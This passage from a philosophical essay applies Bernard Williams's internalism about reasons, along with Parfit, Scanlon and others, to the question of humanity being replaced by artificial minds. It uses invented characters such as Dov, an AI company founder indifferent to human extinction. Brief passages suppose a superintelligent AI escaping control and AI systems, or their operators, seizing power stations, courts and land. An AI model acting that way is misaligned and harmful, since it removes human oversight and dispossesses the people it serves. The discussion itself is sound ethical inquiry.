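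They limit the conclusion in three ways. Partial reasons give way whenever the value of persons is at stake. If altering human moral psychology were the only way to stop terrorists from destroying the world with engineered diseases, we should alter it. Partiality is also no objection to changes that preserve what we value in being human, such as longer lives. And it allows almost any change that happens slowly enough. Parfit had proposed that overlapping chains of memory and character make someone at eighty the same person she was at eight, even if she remembers nothing of being eight. Humanity might likewise remain itself through a long series of small changes, even if its last members looked nothing like its first.

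This last concession, like Panickssery's about slowly altered descendants, helps advocates of merging people with machines more than it helps Shiller, whose artificial minds would replace human children. In their 2016 chapter, Pugh and colleagues cite the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who doubts that belonging to the same species matters at all and thinks it would at most justify doing "marginally more" for humans than for others. They admit that Scheffler himself was sceptical about extending partiality to the whole species when he wrote about it some years before his book on future generations.

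### Is this any better than racial loyalty?

A racist could try to use the whole defence too, by arguing that white people have a history and achievements of their own and so may be partial to one another. John Cottingham, on whom Pugh and colleagues draw, answers that people flourish more when they give up racial partiality. That is true, but as Pugh and colleagues object, it seems to imply that racism would be acceptable if it helped people flourish.

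A better question is what each kind of partiality does to those it leaves out. A landlord who refuses black tenants denies existing people something he owes them, whereas a couple who decide against having an artificial child deny no one anything. But once artificial persons existed, a landlord who turned them away for not being human would look much more like the racist landlord, and the arguments of Scheffler, Cohen, and Pugh and colleagues would not excuse him.

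The comparison becomes uncomfortable if we imagine a racist who harms nobody. He wants there to be white people in the year 3000, and is quietly sorry whenever a nephew marries someone who isn't white. Few of us think well of this wish, yet it sounds much like the wish for there to be human beings in the year 3000.

The great-uncle's wish is wrong because nothing worth keeping disappears when populations mix. His nephew's children will learn the family's songs and jokes, quarrel with their parents and visit them in hospital. He regrets the loss of a skin colour, which never contributed anything to what was good in those lives. A woman who wants humanity to continue has to say what would disappear with it to distinguish her wish from his. She can point to childhood, ageing, falling in love, and whatever else in human culture makes sense only to creatures who are born and die. This is a good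 answer if artificial minds will have none of these things.

Carla's answer gets weaker if the artificial people would have all of it. Suppose they grew up slowly, fell in love badly and buried their parents. Someone who still insisted that their bodies be made of cells would be harder to distinguish from the great-uncle. So on an externalist view Ben, who loves Welsh and his choir, is in a better position than Carla, who cares only that the beings are human. Williams would ask only where sound deliberation could lead each of them from what they care about now, while Parfit and Scanlon can ask whether what Carla cares about is worth caring about so exclusively.

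### Heirs

If humanity is certain to die out, partial and impartial reasons no longer conflict. There is no human future to protect, so anyone with impartial reasons to want happy artificial minds can act on them without going against her partial reasons. If Parfit is right about reasons, Carla may have such impartial reasons even though a universe of happy machines seems no better to her than an empty one.

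Lavazza and Vilaça propose keeping artificial successors, which they call our "heirs", in reserve for this situation. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a seriously ill girl wants a robot to learn her daughter's manner and character well enough to take her place. They imagine robots that copy particular people in this way, with algorithms choosing which human traits to pass on and leaving out the antisocial ones.

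Part of their argument relies on Guy Kahane's view that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the value of everything around it. If there is no other sentient life in the universe, life on Earth has all the value there is, and its end might be the end of all value. Williams would call this another attempt to be important from nobody's point of view. Parfit's remark about successors comes close to it.

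Lavazza and Vilaça think humanity's robot heirs would probably not be conscious, and they accept that such heirs would preserve only part of what is valuable in a human world. But they think the heirs might still behave well towards each other, and might one day restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards something like human beings.

The philosopher Alexandre Erler replied to Lavazza and Vilaça in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*. He calls their proposal an insurance policy and worries that it accepts extinction too quickly, since the money and talent might do more good if spent on preventing the catastrophe. He grants that refusing to plan for the worst could be irresponsible. But one possible catastrophe is a superintelligent AI that escapes control, and it could stop anyone from making heirs. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of heirs might resist it. Erler answers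 that if friendly machines could do that, we should expect them to be able to save humans too.

He illustrates his doubt about successors without subjective experience by asking us to picture a world of systems like AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, each advancing its own field while nobody is conscious. It is hard to see much value in this. On Parfit's view, the impartial reason to create heirs depends largely on there being someone whose life goes well, so that reason would be weak if the heirs were robots that feel nothing. A partial reason might remain, just as a dying man may want his letters kept in an archive that nobody visits.

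Erler thinks that the reasons to create heirs would be much stronger if the heirs were conscious. But using conscious heirs as insurance against a disaster would raise problems, because people would have to prepare them beforehand. If people built the heirs in advance and kept them running, Scanlon would say that the heirs could object to any principle that treated them as mere backups for humanity. If people kept only the designs, they would owe the heirs nothing yet, but a sudden catastrophe might leave nobody to build them.

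## Does internalism let off those who do not care about humanity?

Carla can reject the replacement argument because nothing in her S responds to the happiness of artificial minds. But people she very much wants to stop can appeal to Williams's thesis too.

Dov, another invented character, runs an AI company. He expects the systems he is building to leave no room for human beings within two centuries, by which time he will be long dead. Unlike Shiller, he doesn't argue for this outcome, since he doesn't care about the happiness of machines either. He loves hard engineering problems and wants to solve this one. He has no children and no false beliefs about what may happen, and he has imagined the end of humanity as patiently as anyone could and still doesn't mind it.

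If Williams is right, human survival gives Dov no reason to stop. When Carla tells him that it does, she makes the same mistake as the advocate who tells her that she has a reason to make way for happier minds, so she can't consistently use the thesis to answer the advocate. Dov's love of engineering even gives him a reason to carry on. Since he cares about nothing that weighs against it, he may have most reason to build the systems that replace us.

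### "Anything goes"

Savulescu thinks that consequences like this discredit the whole view. In a passage that Grau quotes, he says that on this view parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to, and that "anything could go depending on what we happened to care about". He concludes that there would be no reason to care about anything at all.

The conclusion goes too far. Grau replies that someone who does not care about something may still be able to come to care about it through sound deliberation, and can then have a reason to care now. This reply is convincing for most neglectful fathers, who remember being children and wince when they see someone else's child hurt. It is probably just as convincing for most people who build AI, since they also have attachments from which to deliberate, such as nieces, home towns and favourite books.

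It doesn't help with Dov, who has already deliberated. Grau's reply suggests that few people, perhaps none, are like Dov, but it gives Dov no reason. An internalist who isn't persuaded by Kant's argument or Smith's has to accept one part of Savulescu's complaint, that there is nothing everyone must have a reason to care about, not even the survival of humanity.

Internalism does not imply, though, that people may do whatever they like, which is what "anything goes" usually means. Ruffo (2022), in *O internalismo de razões de Bernard Williams vs. razões morais*, defends Williams on this point, arguing that having no reason to act morally does not clear someone of what he did. A driver who forces a cyclist into a ditch has driven dangerously even if he cares nothing for cyclists, and we don't wait to learn what he cares about before taking away his licence.

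### What people can truly say about him

Williams thought we can call the cruel husband brutal while denying that he had a reason to be nicer, and that we can state facts with such words. He relied on what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate a person or an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists coward, lie, brutality and gratitude among his examples. Members of a society that has the concept of brutality have some grasp of when the word applies, so they can know that a particular act was brutal.

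Dov is reckless, because he is gambling with the future of billions of people who haven't agreed to it, and callous, because their fear doesn't move him. But he takes no pleasure in suffering, and he isn't especially selfish, since he would do the same work for half the pay. Carla can truthfully call him reckless and callous without claiming anything about his reasons, and other people can act on those judgments. For example, a bank can refuse to lend to a reckless man without asking whether he has a reason to be careful.

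According to the Encyclopedia, Williams also thought that people lose this kind of knowledge when they lose the concept and the way of life around it. If everybody in Dov's industry stopped calling indifference to human extinction callous and started calling it broad-minded, then on Williams's view they would no longer know something about Dov that Carla knows. An externalist can say that Dov's reasons to stop would be the same whatever words his colleagues used.

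### How blame works

Blame seems to go further than calling someone callous. Suppose Dov's colleague Miriam tells him that he should have stopped the project when he saw what it could do. She implies that he had a reason to stop. Williams applied his thesis to blame in the 1989 paper because he thought this implication was often false.

He suggested that blame can help to create the reason it presupposes. Philosophers call such blame proleptic, meaning that the blamer treats something as already there and so helps to bring it about. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, describes Williams's idea as a useful fiction that recruits people into the moral community. Queloz credits the philosopher Miranda Fricker with developing the mechanism, which starts from a more general motive such as the wish for the speaker's respect. With Dov it would work like this:

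1. Miriam blames Dov for ignoring what his work may do to people. She speaks as though human survival had been a reason for him to stop all along.
2. This is false when she says it, because nothing in his S leads to a concern for human survival.
3. But he respects Miriam and wants her to respect him.
4. He realises that he can't keep her respect while he brushes this consideration aside, so he starts to take it seriously.
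5. In time, he comes to care about human survival itself and not only about her opinion of him.
6. He now has the reason that she said he had.

Dov might never come to care about human survival itself. His wish for Miriam's respect gives him a reason to keep it, but he could do that by lying to her about the project. Tsai quotes a remark by Williams about societies that rely on shame. Their members expect hostile reactions from one another, but they also take on the attitudes behind those reactions, such as admiration for one kind of conduct and contempt for another. So a great deal depends on whether Dov wants to deserve Miriam's respect or only to enjoy it, which he could do by deceiving her.

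Tsai distinguishes four kinds of people we might blame: those who care a lot about the moral considerations at stake, those who care a little, those who don't care about them but do care what people think, and those who care about neither. Dov's indifference to human survival puts him in one of the last two groups. If he respects only engineers who share his indifference, condemnation from bishops and newspapers won't move him. It may even harden him because, as Tsai notes, people tend to resent blame they think is unfair. If he cares about nobody's opinion, he has no motive that blame could appeal to.

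The stipulation that Dov has deliberated fully makes things harder still. He has already weighed what Miriam would think of him, so her blame can't remind him of anything he has overlooked. If her blame changes him, it does so as upbringing or McDowell's conversion does, by giving him a concern that his own thinking would not have led him to.

An advocate of succession could use the same method on Carla. If she admired him and he told her often enough that she was hard-hearted, she might begin to care about artificial minds. That change would not show that she had the reason all along, just as it would not if Owen Wingrave were won over by his family's rhetoric.

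### When to be angry and when to leave

Blaming someone like Dov may also seem pointless. In *Properly Proleptic Blame*, Bagley (2017) presents this as a dilemma. If sound deliberation would have led the offender to see what he was ignoring, he has made a mistake, and we could correct him without hostility. If deliberation would not have led him to see it, he is what Williams called a "hard case", and there is no point in demanding that he see it.

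Bagley's solution is that a person's concerns can support several conclusions equally well, so there may be no fact about how much weight he would give to something after sound deliberation. Angry blame is appropriate for such a person because, in blaming him, we demand that he deliberate in one way rather than another, and he is able to do so.

Bagley takes his main example from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox was unfaithful to his first wife, yet he refuses to let his second wife's sister, who has had an affair, spend a single night in his house. His wife Margaret seizes his hands and shouts at him to see the connection. He replies that she is trying to blackmail him. She lets go of his hands, and when they next meet, she returns his keys and says she is leaving him. By then she is no longer angry. Bagley says this is because she no longer has reason to care whether Henry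 understands.

If Dov is as the example describes him, Miriam should do as Margaret finally does. But she can't see what is in his S, and many people who sound like Dov have simply never thought hard about what they are doing, so it makes sense for her to shout before she resigns.

Miriam can also talk to other people. Dov can't build his systems alone, and hardly any of the several hundred people who work for him can be as indifferent as he is. Ruffo observes that blame and advice are still useful on Williams's view because people can take them into account when they deliberate. A young engineer who overhears Miriam's outburst may think about it later.

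### Persuasion and force

Even when argument and blame have failed, people can respond to Dov without locking him up. Colleagues can resign, investors can withdraw their money, and old friends can stop inviting him to dinner. Williams used the term "the morality system" for the modern picture of morality as a set of inescapable obligations. In a line that the Encyclopedia quotes, he complains that this system makes people think that "without its utter voluntariness, there is only force".

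Williams discusses persuasion in "Values, Reasons, and the Theory of Persuasion". His account of reasons suggests a way to tell persuasion from force. A persuader appeals to something the other person cares about and leaves him to draw the conclusion. Someone who uses force changes what the other person can do, or what he will lose by doing it, whether or not he sees any point in the change.

Manipulation lies somewhere in between, and we can identify it by asking, as with Ben's wish for successors, whether the person would keep the new concern after understanding where it came from. Suppose Miriam moves Dov by taking him to meet her grandchildren. He can know exactly what she is doing and still be moved. But if she instead tells him falsely that the rival he most admires despises his project, her influence will end when he finds out that she lied.

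Tsai worries about blame on similar grounds. He argues that when the two people's moral outlooks are very far apart, blame that works begins to resemble manipulation or coercion. If Dov stops only because he fears for his reputation, Miriam has pushed him without convincing him. She may well be right to push, given the stakes, but she can't then claim that he has seen reason.

People may also simply resist. *The Human Prejudice* quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down, because he is defending himself and not his right. The resisters in Williams's story about the aliens don't need to show that the aliens have a reason to go home, and Carla and her friends don't need to show that Dov has a reason to stop before they try to stop him. Unlike the tiger, though, Dov can ask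 what entitles them to interfere, and he lives under the same laws as they do.

### What power has to say for itself

Williams discusses this kind of question in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), a posthumous collection of political essays. For him, the first political question is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. States secure these by holding power over people, but a state can be as frightening as the disorder it replaced. So Williams thinks a state must be able to justify its power to everyone under it in terms that make sense to them. He calls this the basic legitimation demand.

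A state can't meet the demand by showing that it has succeeded in dominating people. The Spartans kept down a population of serfs, the helots, by terror, and Williams regards this as closer to war than to government. He also says that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power in question produced that acceptance by coercion. But he doesn't require everyone to accept what the state says, since some of those who hear it will be anarchists, bandits or plain enemies.

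Williams was writing about states and did not apply the demand to AI succession, so what follows extends his argument. If a government forbids Dov's project, it can tell him that the law binds his competitors too, that it protects him from other people's gambles and them from his, and that his neighbours can't live in safety while any engineer may stake their lives on an experiment. Dov can understand all of this, and some of it concerns his own safety. If he is still unmoved, he is in the position of Williams's bandit. The government could not use the same arguments to justify jailing him for his indifference, since he threatens nobody merely by feeling nothing about the year 2200.

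The law also gives Dov a reason he can recognise, because he wants to go on building things and can't do that in prison.

Suppose instead that Dov's systems come to control the power stations, the courts and the food supply, and that their operators tell Carla she must give up her home because happier minds need the land. This explains why the operators want the land, but it doesn't explain to Carla why she should regard them as a source of order and protection, because they are what she needs protection from. Ana might see some sense in what they say, since she cares about happy machines, but the operators have to justify their power to Carla as well.

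Shiller avoids this objection by rejecting force, because nobody exercises power over people who freely have fewer children. But the objection applies again if the machines, or the companies that own them, run the schools, write the stories, and can punish anyone who tells different ones. If people came to welcome their own replacement under those conditions, their acceptance would not justify it.

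However, the demand covers only the people who live under a power, not human beings who will never be born. Carla can use it to object when someone forces succession on her, but not when her neighbours choose it for themselves.

### What an externalist can say to him

Parfit and Scanlon could tell Dov that other people's lives and hopes give him a reason to stop, and that he is failing to respond to it. If they are right, what Carla wanted to say to him is true, and Miriam's blame doesn't depend on a fiction.

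The philosopher Onora O'Neill's *Ethics man and Kant countering counsels* reviews the book that contains Williams's paper on blame. She says externalists may blame people for acts they had no internal reason to avoid, but she suspects that many externalists are less interested in blame than Williams supposed. They think the main point of external reasons is to guide people before they act. She adds that grasping a sound external reason may sometimes form or even transform a person's motives.

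Dov has heard the externalist's claim, understood it and not believed it. The externalist can try again with stories, or introduce him to people who are frightened of his work, but an internalist can do these things too. If Dov changed, the externalist would say that he had noticed a reason he always had, and Williams would say that he had acquired one. Some people may respond better to "you have a reason" when they take it to state a fact that doesn't depend on them, but Dov, as described, isn't one of them. Bagley says something similar about blame. He is willing to allow that there are external reasons, but he thinks they would not make it less puzzling to demand recognition from someone whose outlook gives him no way to reach it.

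An externalist also has to show which external reasons there are. If Savulescu's 2010 view is right, Dov could be doing what he has most reason to do, provided his machines turn out to be superior in the way that matters. Shiller would object to Dov's methods if they involved force, but perhaps not to his goal. An externalist can condemn Dov only by adding a claim about the value of human beings or what he owes them.

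The choice between the two theories may matter more to the engineer on the train than to Dov. She has some feeling for both humanity and the machines, and she wants to know whether to resign. Parfit would tell her that she could think as clearly as possible about everything she cares about and still get the answer wrong, which Williams would deny.
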